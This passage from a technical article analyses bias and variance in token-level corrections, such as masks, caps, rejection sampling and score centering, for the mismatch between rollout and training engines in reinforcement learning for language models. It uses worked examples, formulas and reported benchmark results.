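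Importance weights become less useful as the ratios spread out. A common measure of this is the *effective sample size*, the share of the batch that would give the same precision if all samples counted equally. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the effective sample size fell below one half at step 11, and the model then began to diverge from the one trained on fresh samples. By step 40 its accuracy was 0.5%. When the trainer instead copied its parameters to the rollout engine each time the effective sample size fell below one half, average accuracy was 36.6%, although one of the three runs still collapsed. Training on fresh samples reached 57.6%.

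A stricter token filter could not replace that refresh, because it acts only on tokens that the rollout engine has sampled. In two other runs, Li and colleagues clipped the update ratio and corrected for numerical disagreement, but never refreshed the rollout engine. The models collapsed while the usual divergence measure, calculated on the engine's own text, stayed normal. On text from the updated models, about 90% of the divergence came from tokens to which the initial model had given a probability below 0.001. The stale engine rarely sampled those tokens, so a filter on its output could rarely act on them.

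## The bias that dropped tokens leave in the gradient

Dropping tokens that fail a threshold changes the direction of the average update, because those tokens are not a random selection. Li and Liu (2025) describe mismatched samples as harming training through bias, which pushes the optimiser towards the wrong solution, and variance, which makes it stall. Masking reduces variance but introduces some bias. The amount of bias depends mostly on whether the mask drops tokens that the rollout engine samples too often or too rarely.

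### The missing term

Take one position in a response, with $p_v$ for the trainer's probability of token $v$, $q_v$ for the rollout engine's, $k_v = p_v/q_v$ for the mismatch ratio and $u_v$ for the score. Let $A_v$ be the average advantage of the responses that continue with token $v$. The correct expected update at this position is

$$g = \sum_v p_v A_v u_v$$

IcePop gives each accepted token its exact weight $k_v$. The rollout engine samples the token with probability $q_v$, and $q_v k_v = p_v$, so the accepted tokens contribute exactly what they should. The rejected tokens contribute nothing, which leaves

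$$\mathbb E[\hat g] = g - \sum_{v\ \text{rejected}} p_v A_v u_v$$

The bias is the last sum, including its minus sign. It weights each rejected token by its probability under the trainer, whereas the rejected share in a training log depends on how often the rollout engine sampled such tokens. The formula does not account for the earlier text also coming from the rollout engine, a mismatch that no token-level rule corrects.

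### A reward that should teach the model nothing

Marek and Ryabinin, in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, consider an environment that gives every response a reward of 1. There is nothing to learn, so the correct expected update is zero. If a rule gives token $v$ the weight $w_v$, the update that remains is

$$\bar u = \sum_v q_v w_v u_v$$

This is the *mean-score bias*, which Marek and Ryabinin call drift. For the weighted mask, the accepted tokens contribute $\sum p_v \nabla \log p_v$, which equals $\nabla \sum p_v$, the gradient of their total probability. Under a constant positive reward, the mask therefore trains the model to prefer the tokens that pass the filter.

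The effect is easiest to see in the logits. The score of a sampled token raises its own logit by $1-p_v$ and lowers every other logit $j$ by $p_j$, so the expected change in logit $j$ is

$$q_j w_j - p_j \sum_v q_v w_v$$

The next table applies this to an invented example with a three-token vocabulary and a constant reward of 1.

| | Likely token | Unlikely token | Rare token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer probability | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
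| Rollout probability | 0.92 | 0.077 | 0.003 |
| Mismatch ratio | 0.98 | 1.04 | 6.7 |
| Logit change, no correction | +0.020 | −0.003 | −0.017 |
| Logit change, weighted mask, 0.5 to 5 | +0.018 | +0.0016 | −0.0196 |
| Logit change, cap of 5 | +0.0045 | +0.0004 | −0.0049 |

The rollout engine produces the rare token less than a sixth as often as the trainer would. Each sample of another token lowers the rare token's logit slightly, and there are too few samples of the rare token to offset this. The exact correction would weight each of those samples by 6.7 and bring every logit change to zero. The mask removes them, so the rare token's logit falls a little further than it does with no correction. The cap keeps most of their weight and leaves a quarter of the mask's error.

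A single push of this size is harmless, but Marek and Ryabinin argue that repeated pushes are dangerous. Without a correction, the mean-score bias trains the model to imitate the distorted version of itself that the rollout engine runs. This imitation would eventually settle if that version were fixed, but the rollout engine receives the new weights after each update and distorts them again, so the target keeps moving in the same direction.

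They tested this on a 1.7-billion-parameter model by adding a small perturbation to the rollout engine's weights. Of three reward schemes, rewards of 1 and 0 gave the least stable training when the engine received regular updates, but were the only stable choice when it never received them. This result fits their explanation well, although an artificial perturbation of the weights is a cruder distortion than rounding.

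With a mask, the policy learns to imitate only the accepted tokens. If the engine keeps undersampling the same token, the filter keeps rejecting it, and training with a constant positive reward keeps lowering its logit. The update gets smaller as the token's probability falls, but it does not change sign.

### The lost lesson

Under a constant reward, the model has nothing specific to learn from the rejected token, but with real rewards, the mask also discards what the model would have learned from that token's own result.

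Suppose the three tokens above are candidates for the first word of a response. The rare one always leads to a correct answer, and the other two do so a quarter of the time. The rollout engine's responses then have an average reward of about 0.252. Subtracting this gives the rare token an advantage of about 0.748 and each of the others about −0.002. The expected change in the rare token's logit is:

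| Rule | Change in the rare token's logit |
|---|---|
| Exact correction | +0.0147 |
| Cap of 5 | +0.0110 |
| No correction | +0.0022 |
| Weighted mask, 0.5 to 5 | +0.00004 |

The cap preserves three quarters of this token's contribution to the gradient, while the mask preserves almost none of it. With no correction, the contribution would be about fifty times as large as it is with the mask.

### Why the upper bound costs more than the lower one

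The rollout engine sometimes makes the opposite error and samples a token far too often. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a multimodal model, traces many collapsed responses to one or a few such tokens. Their rollout probability could exceed 0.4 while their trainer probability was as low as 0.01. For the other tokens in the same response, the two probabilities differed by about 0.001 on average.

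A vocabulary of two tokens is enough to reproduce this case, again with invented numbers and a constant reward of 1.

| | Likely token | Oversampled token |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer probability | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Rollout probability | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Mismatch ratio | 1.65 | 0.025 |
| Logit change, no correction | −0.39 | +0.39 |
| Logit change, weighted mask, 0.5 to 5 | +0.0099 | −0.0099 |
| Logit change, cap of 5 | 0 | 0 |

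Here the mask cuts the error from 0.39 to about 0.01. The cap leaves no error because neither ratio exceeds it, so both tokens keep their exact weights. A weight of 0.025 is enough to reduce the oversampled token to its proper influence.

The two examples differ because the rejected tokens had different probabilities under the trainer. With an exact correction, token $v$ has coefficient $p_v$ in the average update. The next table shows the size of each rule's error in that coefficient for tokens outside the band.

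| Rule | Oversampled token | Undersampled token |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | $q_v - p_v$ | $p_v - q_v$ |
| Mask, with or without weights | $p_v$ | $p_v$ |
| Cap at $C$ | 0 | $p_v - Cq_v$ |

For an undersampled token, $p_v$ is always larger than $p_v - q_v$, so dropping the token leaves a larger error than ignoring the mismatch. For an oversampled token, dropping is better than ignoring when $p_v$ is less than half of $q_v$, that is, when $k$ is below 0.5. Ring-1T and GLM-5 both use this value as their lower bound. But IcePop also applies weights, and an oversampled token that keeps its weight has no error. The lower bound therefore makes IcePop's gradient slightly less accurate, while the upper bound can make it much less accurate. These errors are for single tokens, and they can partly cancel or add up across a batch.

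One-sided masks have only an upper bound, which is the more harmful one. Swift's version keeps the weights, so it at least reduces variance by dropping tokens with large weights. ROME's version has no weights. The undersampled tokens it removes would have had a weight of 1 and added no extra variance, while oversampled tokens keep their full weight. With an upper bound of 2, it would accept both tokens in the last example and leave the whole error of 0.39. To limit bias, a mask without weights needs a lower bound more than an upper one.

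The same asymmetry makes the rejected share a poor guide to the bias. With a band of 0.5 to 5, the total trainer probability of tokens below the band is less than half their share of the samples, while for tokens above it the total is more than five times their share. *Every Step Evolves* reports that IcePop rejects one to two tokens per thousand. The filter would remove less than 0.1% of the trainer's probability if all of those tokens fell below the band, but at least 0.5% if they all fell above it.

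A trainer can use the ratios it already has to estimate how much trainer probability is lost to rejection. The exact ratio averages 1 at every position, because $\sum_v q_v k_v = \sum_v p_v = 1$, and Yu and colleagues measured an average of 1.0000 over about 12 million tokens on each of their two models. If the trainer sets rejected weights to zero and averages over all tokens, including the rejected ones, the shortfall from 1 estimates the lost probability. In the three-token example, the average falls to 0.98. The estimate is noisy when the loss comes from a few tokens with very large ratios, since most batches contain none of them.

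### Masks without weights, and changed denominators

A pure mask leaves the accepted tokens at their uncorrected frequencies and still omits the rejected ones. In the three-token example, the logit changes under a constant reward become +0.0227, −0.0028 and −0.0199, slightly worse than with the weighted mask or with no correction. In the two-token example, the pure mask leaves a smaller error than the weighted mask (0.006 versus 0.0099), but this is because it gives the likely token a total weight of 0.60 when it should be 0.99, which shrinks everything the model could learn at that position along with the error.

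Dividing the loss by the number of accepted tokens does not remove the bias either, because it changes only the size of the update. The size correction also depends on the fraction of samples rejected, when it should depend on the trainer probability lost. If every position looked like the three-token example, the filter would reject 0.3% of samples, and the new denominator would enlarge the update by 0.3%, although the lost trainer probability is 2%. If every position looked like the two-token example, the filter would reject 40% of samples, but the weights of the remaining tokens would still add up to 0.99 of the correct total, so dividing by the smaller count would make the update about 65% too large.

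verl has an option that Li calls batch normalisation, which divides all weights by their average so that the new average is 1. This does compensate for lost trainer probability, but again only in size. In the three-token example it would strengthen the push on the rare token from −0.0196 to −0.020.

An accurate correction has to subtract the average score of the accepted tokens from each accepted token's score. In *Taming the Tail*, Li and colleagues derive this term for their method, which excludes very unlikely tokens from the vocabulary and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The resulting scores average zero, so a constant reward has no effect. A ratio mask lacks this term because it sets the loss of rejected tokens to zero but leaves the softmax over the whole vocabulary unchanged.

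### Why group averages do not cancel the bias

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, so when all rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the mean-score bias disappears. When rewards differ, the bias can remain, because the advantages average to zero only over whole responses. At a given position inside a response, the expected advantage is usually nonzero.

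Suppose the three-token choice comes up midway through a promising solution. Whichever token follows, 90% of continuations succeed, and the group's average reward is 0.25, so all three tokens have an advantage of 0.65. The choice doesn't affect the outcome, so the correct update is still zero, but the mask lowers the rare token's logit by 0.65 × 0.0196, or about 0.013. If an earlier mistake makes every continuation fail, the advantage is −0.25 and the same mask raises the logit by about 0.005. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the sign of the advantage, even though the mask itself does not.

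These pushes would cancel over a batch only if the bias were the same in successful and failed responses. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, derive exactly what remains. With token-level weights and a group-average baseline, the expected update contains the extra term

$$\mathrm{Cov}\left(R,\ \sum_t \bar u_t\right)$$

where $R$ is the reward of a response and $\bar u_t$ is the mean-score bias at its $t$-th position. (The formula applies when the baseline leaves out the response's own reward. Including it only multiplies the update by a constant.)

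Suppose half the responses succeed with a reward of 1 and half fail with a reward of 0, and that the bias sums to $a$ over each successful response and $b$ over each failed one. The advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, so the bias contributes $0.25(a-b)$ to the gradient on average. This is zero only if $a$ equals $b$, which is unlikely because successful and failed responses contain different text. Even if the bias were the same at every position, $a$ and $b$ would differ if successful responses were longer or shorter than failed ones.

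Han and Hu also explain why the extra term vanishes when weights apply to whole responses. All responses to a prompt then share one mean score, so multiplying that score by advantages that sum to zero gives a total of zero. With exact token weights, the term vanishes because $\bar u_t$ is zero everywhere. The problem is therefore specific to token-level rules that cap weights or drop tokens.

Their target is the covariance between the reward and the *weighted* score. A rejected token has weight zero, so it contributes nothing to this target, and removing the extra term would not recover its learning signal.

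Centring rewards on the group average makes the bias smaller. In the experiment with perturbed rollout weights, group-centred rewards gave the most stable training of the three reward schemes when the rollout engine received regular updates. Marek and Ryabinin attribute this to a reduced mean-score bias, and the formula supports their explanation, since the bias is multiplied by the advantage and so shrinks when the advantage is near zero.

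### Whether masking reduces variety

In the three-token example, the mask raises the likely token's probability and lowers the rare one's, which would make the model's output less varied. After a mistake, the effect reverses and the output would become more varied. The formula therefore doesn't determine whether masks raise or lower entropy overall, and published measurements conflict.

*Every Step Evolves* found that the tokens IcePop removes come disproportionately from high-entropy positions. IcePop's developers credit the default band with making the samples more diverse, although one would expect removing such tokens to reduce exploration. In contrast, *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) reports rapid entropy collapse in a multimodal model trained with IcePop's mask and GSPO, a relative of GRPO that uses one ratio for a whole response. It attributes the collapse to the removal of many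 *low*-entropy responses. This is weak evidence about token masks, because the filter acted on whole responses and the report uses "entropy collapse" for a sharp rise as well as a sharp fall.

Yu and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison, changing only the correction rule. The values are averages over the last third of training on the smallest of their three mixture-of-experts models.

| Rule | Training reward | Entropy |
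|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.732 | 0.220 |
| Exact ratio | 0.829 | 0.102 |
| IcePop, 0.5 to 5 | 0.859 | 0.113 |
| Truncation at 2 | 0.861 | 0.064 |

IcePop and truncation reached almost the same reward, but the model trained with IcePop kept nearly twice the entropy. This is evidence against the idea that a token mask reduces variety more than a cap does. Entropy also fell by half with the exact ratio, which has no masking bias, so most of the decline probably reflects ordinary learning.

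These runs hardly test the upper bound, though. IcePop removed about 3.6% of tokens, most with ratios below 0.5. Even if all the removed tokens had ratios below 0.5, the lost trainer probability would have been less than 2%.

### What the bias buys

Yu and colleagues prove that the expected squared error of the gradient from $n$ independent tokens is

$$\mathbb E\|\hat g - g\|^2 = \|b\|^2 + \frac{V}{n}$$

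where $b$ is the bias and $V$ is the variance of one token's weighted contribution. More data reduces the second term only. The two examples give the following values for a constant reward, measured on the logits.

| | Rare token undersampled: squared bias | Rare token undersampled: variance | Token oversampled: squared bias | Token oversampled: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.00070 | 0.148 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
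| Weighted mask, 0.5 to 5 | 0.00071 | 0.152 | 0.00020 | 0.00013 |
| Cap of 5 | 0.00004 | 0.286 | 0 | 0.00082 |
| Exact correction | 0 | 0.389 | 0 | 0.00082 |

When the rollout engine undersamples the rare token, the mask has less than half the variance of the exact correction. The mask has a smaller total error than the cap up to about 200 samples, and the exact correction does above about 2,300. But making no correction gives slightly lower variance and total error than the mask, so here the mask only undoes a problem that the weights created.

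When the engine oversamples a token, any of the three corrections is far better than none. The exact weights do better than the mask from the fourth sample on, and the lower bound reduces variance by a negligible amount compared with the 0.48 without a correction.

Every position updates the same weights, so the effect of the bias depends on how it combines across positions. The number of samples at a single position, rarely even two, seems on its own to favour the rule with the least variance. Bias that points in unrelated directions at different positions averages out much as noise does. But if the rollout engine's probabilities are wrong in the same way for similar tokens throughout the data, the relevant $n$ is the number of all such positions, and the bias remains after the noise has averaged out.

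The learning rate matters too. Li and Liu use a standard lemma for smooth objectives. With step size $\eta$, a limit $L$ on the curvature and a batch gradient of variance $V_B$, the expected improvement in the objective $J$ from one update satisfies

$$\mathbb E[\Delta J] \ge \eta\, g\cdot(g+b) - \frac{L\eta^2}{2}\left(\|g+b\|^2 + V_B\right)$$

The variance term contains $\eta^2$, whereas the bias appears in the term with $\eta$. Halving the step size and taking twice as many steps would therefore halve the total damage from variance but leave the main effect of the bias unchanged. In long runs with small steps, noisy weights should do less harm than biased ones, provided no single update is large enough to ruin the model.

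Yu and colleagues' measurements allow a rough estimate of when a cap reduces the error. On their untrained mixture-of-experts model, the exact ratio added 0.0132 to the variance of an uncorrected token, while their confidence-dependent cap added 0.0081 and had a bias of 0.0064. By the error formula, the cap's 0.0051 reduction in variance outweighs its squared bias only up to about 125 independent tokens. Each update in their training runs used about a thousand responses, so the exact correction should have had the smaller average error at the start of training.

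The balance changes as training goes on, because in the trained model a single extreme weight can dominate a batch. An average error also doesn't show how much harm a single bad update can do. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), which describes a language model trained on responses of up to 65,536 tokens, reports masking tokens rather than capping their ratios, to avoid noisy updates from excessive ratios. It also reports that without a remedy the mismatch could crash a run after several days.

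Marek and Ryabinin compared the rules using the same objective and one update per batch. They trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model while lowering the precision of the rollout engine. With 8-bit numbers, training was stable even without a correction. When the engine stored its context in 4-bit numbers, the uncorrected run collapsed within 200 steps, and the run using the mask with bounds of 0.5 and 5 collapsed late in training. The run using truncation at 2 stayed stable.

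Marek and Ryabinin also tested a small model with strong noise in the rollout weights. The mask failed on its own but worked once they subtracted the mean weighted score. That version still discarded the learning signal from rejected tokens, so the mean-score bias was probably the more harmful part. They deliberately made the mismatch severe and kept responses short to approximate long training under milder conditions.

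In Yu and colleagues' accuracy results, by contrast, IcePop beats truncation on two of three models. The thresholds may explain the conflict. IcePop's mask, with an upper bound of 5, keeps the exact weight of a token whose ratio is 3, while truncation at 2 cuts that weight by a third. When the ratio exceeds 5, the mask drops the token entirely, while truncation keeps it with a weight of 2. The mask should therefore do better when few ratios exceed 5, and truncation when many do. This explanation fits both sets of results, but neither group compared a token-level mask with token-level truncation at the same upper threshold.

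This kind of bias cannot fully explain the measured differences in accuracy. In the three-token example, a cap of 1, which removes all weight above 1, would give logit changes of +0.018, −0.0014 and −0.0166, about the same as no correction. Yet Yu and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 8.75 with that cap and 30.99 with no correction. That gap is too large to ignore, although the comparison is imperfect because PPO's clip probably acted on a different ratio in the uncorrected run.

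On this evidence, an upper bound is worth its bias when a few extreme weights would otherwise dominate the update. Capping those weights is better if the tokens are informative, while dropping the tokens makes more sense if the trainer's probability is wrong, because the lost contribution is then smaller than $p_v$ suggests. A lower bound is useful mainly in a mask without weights. With weights, it barely reduces variance, so it is justified only if the tokens it removes are corrupt.

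## Corrections that keep the rejected tokens' share

A mask removes a token's whole contribution when its ratio leaves the band. Three methods published in 2026 avoid this fixed cut-off. Jackpot and selective importance sampling accept or reject tokens at random, with probabilities taken from standard rejection sampling. Score centering keeps every token and subtracts the mean-score bias from the gradient.

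### Textbook rejection sampling

Rejection sampling turns draws from one distribution into draws from another. Let $M$ be the largest ratio $p_v/q_v$ of trainer to rollout probability over the whole vocabulary. The program draws token $v$ from $q$ and accepts it with probability

$$\frac{p_v}{M q_v}$$

The chance of drawing $v$ and then accepting it is $q_v \times p_v/(Mq_v) = p_v/M$. This is proportional to $p_v$, so the accepted tokens follow the trainer's distribution exactly. The table applies the rule to the three-token example from the previous section, where $M$ is about 6.7.

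| | Likely token | Unlikely token | Rare token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer probability | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Rollout probability | 0.92 | 0.077 | 0.003 |
| Chance of acceptance | 0.147 | 0.156 | 1 |
| Share of accepted tokens | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Share after a mask, 0.5 to 5 | 0.923 | 0.077 | 0 |

Only 15% of the tokens are accepted, because the overall acceptance rate is $1/M$. The mask keeps 99.7% of all tokens, but the kept tokens follow the rollout distribution restricted to the band.

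Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Jackpot* that the textbook rule is unusable with real vocabularies. Among more than 100,000 tokens, some rare token will have a very large ratio, which makes $M$ so large that the rule rejects nearly everything.

Exact rejection sampling also gives too little weight to positions with a large $M$, because few of their tokens are accepted. Multiplying each accepted token's contribution by $M$ corrects this and makes the average update the same as with exact importance weights. But the random acceptance test adds noise, so the average squared weight in the example is 6.7, compared with 1.10 for importance weights. When both probabilities are known, exact rejection sampling is therefore a noisier version of exact importance sampling.

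### Jackpot: rejection on a budget

Jackpot replaces $M$ with a smaller number $\lambda$ that the user chooses. For each token it works as follows.

1. Accept the token with probability $\min(1,\ p_v/(\lambda q_v))$.
2. If the token fails, set its loss to zero and keep the rest of the response. The rollout engine doesn't generate anything again.
3. Compute the overall chance of acceptance at that position, $Z = \sum_v \min(q_v,\ p_v/\lambda)$.
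4. Give an accepted token the weight $Z\max(\lambda,\ p_v/q_v)$, which corrects the mismatch that remains after the test.
5. Cap that weight at a fixed maximum, typically between 2 and 10.

Chen and colleagues prove that no other rule with the same average acceptance rate brings the accepted tokens closer to the trainer's distribution in KL divergence.

Step 3 needs a sum over the whole vocabulary, which would take too much memory, so Jackpot sums over the 20 most likely tokens of each model instead. Leaving out the other tokens makes this approximate $Z$ too small, so the trainer rescales it. The true $Z$ is the expected acceptance rate, so the trainer divides the fraction of tokens it accepted in the batch by the batch average of the approximate $Z$, then multiplies every approximate $Z$ by the result. Even with ten tokens from each model, the sum before rescaling was at least 87% of the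 true value at the start of training and over 99.98% soon afterwards. With 20 tokens, the whole method added less than 3% to the computation.

The recommended setting is $\lambda = 1$, which accepts every undersampled token and thins out the oversampled ones. Thinning works well in the earlier two-token example, where the rollout engine samples a token with probability 0.40 and the trainer gives it 0.01. The rule accepts this token 2.5% of the time, and the KL divergence from the trainer's distribution falls from 0.46 to 0.0015. In the three-token example, thinning does almost nothing because rejection can't create the missing samples of the rare token, whose share rises only from 0.30% to 0.31%. With $\lambda = 2$ that share would reach 0.6%, but the rule would reject half of all tokens.

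In that case, the correction has to come from the weights. The rare token gets a weight of about 6.5, close to its ratio of 6.7. Without the cap, token $v$ contributes $Zp_v$ on average, so the average update at each position has the right direction and is only scaled by $Z$. At $\lambda = 1$, $Z$ is one minus the total variation distance between the two distributions, so positions where they overlap little count for less. Any advantage over truncation probably comes from this scaling, since the random test otherwise only adds noise to ordinary importance weights.

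Chen and colleagues tested Jackpot on a much larger mismatch than two engines produce. They used a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to generate the responses for training a model with 4 or 8 billion. They also trained the small model, partly to imitate the large one. The table compares Jackpot with truncation, which was also combined with an imitation loss, and with training the large model on its own samples.

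| Trained model and test | Own samples | Truncation | Jackpot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, MATH-500 | 80.8 | 73.7 | 80.5 |
| 4B, AMC 2022–23 | 58.1 | 46.4 | 59.5 |
| 8B, MATH-500 | 79.5 | 76.5 | 82.7 |
| 8B, AMC 2022–23 | 61.1 | 56.6 | 62.0 |

Jackpot recovers nearly all of the loss, at least for about 300 updates. Training could still diverge after that.

Jackpot's advantage disappears with the milder mismatch that token masks usually handle. When the same 4-billion-parameter model generated its own responses with an 8-bit context cache, truncation scored 83.7 on MATH-500 and Jackpot scored 81.3. Results on stale data were mixed. These runs switched off PPO's clip and made many updates on each large batch. With 64 updates per batch, Jackpot (80.1) and truncation on the total ratio (79.5) were about equal on MATH-500, and truncation was ahead on the AMC problems. With 128 updates, the truncation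 run collapsed to 19.1, while Jackpot reached 80.0.

In an ablation without the weights, the random test alone prevented a crash with an 8-bit rollout engine and fresh data. With stale data, the run reached 78.8 on MATH-500 before collapsing, compared with 83.8 for the full method. The result with fresh data is hard to reconcile with Yu and colleagues' experiments. At $\lambda = 1$, a token with ratio $k$ below 1 survives with probability $k$ and any other token always survives, so the test alone gives the same average update as truncation at 1. Yu and colleagues found that this truncation ruined a small mixture-of-experts model. Differences in the models or the rest of the training recipe may explain the conflict, but nobody seems to have compared the random test with truncation directly.

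### Selective importance sampling

*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li, Li et al., 2026) uses the textbook test but keeps the tokens that fail it. Its method, selective importance sampling (SIS), computes $M$ from the sampling policy's ten most probable tokens and accepts a token with probability $k/M$, where $k$ is the token's ratio. Accepted tokens get a weight of 1, while rejected tokens keep their ordinary weight $k$, subject to the training algorithm's clipping, if any. Tokens outside the top ten skip the test and also keep their weights. The denominator of $k$ comes from the rollout logits, so the ratio can include drift as well as numerical mismatch.

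The argument for a weight of 1 is that accepted tokens already follow the trainer's distribution. The paper concludes that the change introduces no bias. This is true of the accepted tokens taken alone, but not of the two groups together. The test has removed a disproportionate number of high-ratio tokens from the rejected group, so $k$ is no longer the right weight for what remains there. If the test covers the whole vocabulary, the average coefficient of token $v$ is

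$$q_v\left[\frac{k_v}{M} + \left(1-\frac{k_v}{M}\right)k_v\right] = p_v\left(1+\frac{1-k_v}{M}\right)$$

when it should be $p_v$. The error is largest for the token with the largest ratio. Its acceptance probability is 1, so it always gets a weight of 1, and its coefficient is $q_v$, the same as with no correction. In the three-token example, the rare token ends up with 0.003 instead of 0.02. SIS therefore keeps every token in the update, but among the top ten it takes the correction away from exactly those that need it most. This also limits variance, much as a cap would.

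SIS nevertheless raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks by 1.1 to 6.4 points across three training algorithms and two Qwen3 models. On search tasks, the gains were 0.6 to 3.1 points. The following averages are for the 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. DAPO is a version of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit.

| Method | Without SIS | With SIS |
|---|---|---|
| All weights 1 | 47.3 | |
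| Exact ratio, no clip | 48.1 | 51.8 |
| GRPO | 49.1 | 52.6 |
| DAPO | 51.2 | 55.1 |
| Truncation | 54.4 | |

Truncation is simpler and beat two of the three SIS versions, coming within a point of the best. SIS without a clip (second row) mixes weights of 1 with exact ratios, yet it scored more than three points higher than either alone. The formula doesn't explain this gap, though lower variance may be part of the reason.

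SIS also outperformed its baselines when the trainer made 4, 8 or 16 updates per batch. On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, plain DAPO collapsed. SIS and routing replay each reduced the instability, and combining them gave the best accuracy. The test adds about 1% to training time, and raising the number of candidate tokens from 10 to 100 changed average accuracy by little more than a point. The comparisons don't include a mask on the mismatch ratio.

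### Score centering

Marek and Ryabinin start from the update that sampling from the rollout engine produces. With $R$ for the advantage, $u$ for the score and $\bar u = \sum_v q_v u_v$ for the average score under the rollout distribution, the expected update at one position splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb E_q[R\,u] = \mathbb E_q[R]\,\bar u + \mathrm{Cov}_q(R, u)$$

The first part is the mean-score bias multiplied by the average advantage. It contains no information about which token led to which result. The covariance contains all of that information. Score centering subtracts $\bar u$ from every token's score, which removes the first part:

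$$\mathbb E_q[R\,(u-\bar u)] = \mathrm{Cov}_q(R, u)$$

If the engines agree, $\bar u$ is zero and nothing changes. If they disagree, the subtracted amount doesn't depend on which token the engine drew, so a rare token can't multiply the gradient by 50 as it can with importance weights. Subtracting the expected reward at each point in the response would also cancel the bias, but would require a second model to predict that reward.

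As a loss for sampled token $y$, the rule is

$$L = -R\left(\log p_y - \sum_v \mathrm{sg}[q_v]\log p_v\right)$$

where sg means that the gradient calculation treats the value as a constant. The sum needs the rollout engine's probability for every token in the vocabulary. For Qwen3's 152,000 tokens, this takes about 608 kilobytes per position, or 20 terabytes for 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens.

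Marek and Ryabinin therefore record only the 128 likeliest tokens, the head $H$, and assume that the remaining probability is spread in the same proportions as in the trainer's distribution. If the head's total probability is $Q_H$ in the rollout engine and $P_H$ in the trainer, the scale factor for this tail is

$$\rho = \frac{1-Q_H}{1-P_H}$$

Because the trainer's own scores average to zero over the whole vocabulary, the tail's contribution is $-\rho$ times the sum of $p_v u_v$ over the head. The average score then needs only the head:

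$$\bar u \approx \sum_{v\in H}(q_v - \rho\, p_v)\,u_v$$

At four bytes for each log-probability and each token ID, this takes about one kilobyte per position, or about 34 gigabytes for the same batch. Runs with this approximation took at most 1% longer than the baselines.

Centering also works with a mask or a cap. If a rule gives token $v$ the weight $w_v$, the trainer subtracts the average weighted score, $\sum_v q_v w_v u_v$. With exact importance weights, this average is already zero. *s³* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning for groups of cooperating models, applies IcePop to data up to four updates old from an 8-bit rollout engine and adds score centering to remove the bias that the mask introduces. It leaves centering off for a smaller model sampled in BF16.

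Han and Hu recommend score centering whenever a rule caps or masks the weights of single tokens, because group averages don't remove the bias in that case. They add that centered scores work even with one response per prompt, because centering lets any constant serve as the baseline without causing bias. The variance is low only if that constant is close to the best one, which differs between prompts. They expect the best constant to be above the average reward, since longer responses have larger total scores and often earn higher rewards.

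### Quantised and stale rollout engines

Marek and Ryabinin's first comparison used a 0.6-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles, with random noise added to the rollout engine's weights. Training with truncation was stable at the lowest of three noise levels, but collapsed after about 180 steps at the middle level and about 40 at the highest. At the highest level, only the runs with score centering avoided collapse, whether or not they also used a cap or mask.

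On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, centering's advantage depended on how coarse the rollout engine's number format was. With 8-bit floating-point numbers, even the uncorrected run reached 58% accuracy. With a 4-bit floating-point cache, centering and truncation nearly tied, at 52% and 51%. Centering was clearly better only with 8-bit integers and a 4-bit integer cache, where it reached 30%, compared with 12% for truncation and less than 5% for every other method. These accuracies were measured on the rollout engine's answers during training, not on a separate test. In the two coarser settings, centering had four or five runs, and most of the weaker methods had one.

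Stale data changed how the methods ranked. When the small model's rollout engine received new weights only every 64 steps, centering alone did worse than centering combined with a cap or a mask. PPO had collapsed with the quantised engine but did not collapse here.

Li and colleagues separated the two sources of mismatch more cleanly in their 40-step runs with the same small model. Training on fresh samples reached 46.5% test accuracy.

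| Correction | 8-bit engine | Stale engine | 8-bit and stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Truncation at 2 | 43.2 | 20.9 | 27.1 |
| Score centering | 46.5 | 12.2 | 18.4 |
| Centering and truncation | 46.0 | 32.0 | 30.5 |

They attribute the difference to the error that remains after centering, because the covariance still uses the rollout engine's probabilities instead of the trainer's. With up-to-date weights, this error stays about the same size during training. With stale weights, it enters the next update, which moves the trainer further from the rollout engine and makes the next error larger. Importance weights correct part of the error as long as the ratios remain moderate. The combination therefore seems the safer default, since it loses almost nothing with the 8-bit engine and gains much more with the stale one.

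### Where centering fails

Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Score Centering*, criticise the method on two grounds, the first being its 128-token approximation. In their replacement, the rollout engine randomly draws 32 to 512 additional tokens at each position from the distribution it has already computed, and the trainer averages their scores. This estimate is noisy but has no systematic error. It led to a better final score than the top-128 version in every comparison, both on arithmetic puzzles and for a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics.

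Marek and Ryabinin had found that even the top 32 tokens did as well as the full vocabulary. The conflict may come from response length, since their responses had at most 1,024 tokens, while those in the newer mathematics runs had up to 16,384. The size of the gain is uncertain because the newer result comes from one mathematics run per method.

Centering would not resolve the second criticism even with a perfect average. The advantage of a token depends on how the response continues, and the rollout engine's older policy wrote the continuation. In the survival game Crafter, for example, gathering a resource has little value under the old policy if that policy never uses it, but may have a lot under the current one.

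To limit the problem, regularised score centering adds a penalty on the KL divergence between the current policy and the one that produced the data. Bai and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on six interactive tasks, refreshing the rollout engine every 64 updates. The table gives final scores for four of the tasks, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Centering | Centering and truncation | Importance weights and PPO clip | Regularised, with truncation |
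|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (shopping) | 41.4 | 52.2 | 74.8 | 74.8 |
| AppWorld (using apps) | 12.3 | 12.3 | 9.4 | 14.0 |
| BabyAI (navigation) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 18.1 |
| Crafter (survival) | 1.1 | 3.3 | 9.3 | 14.2 |

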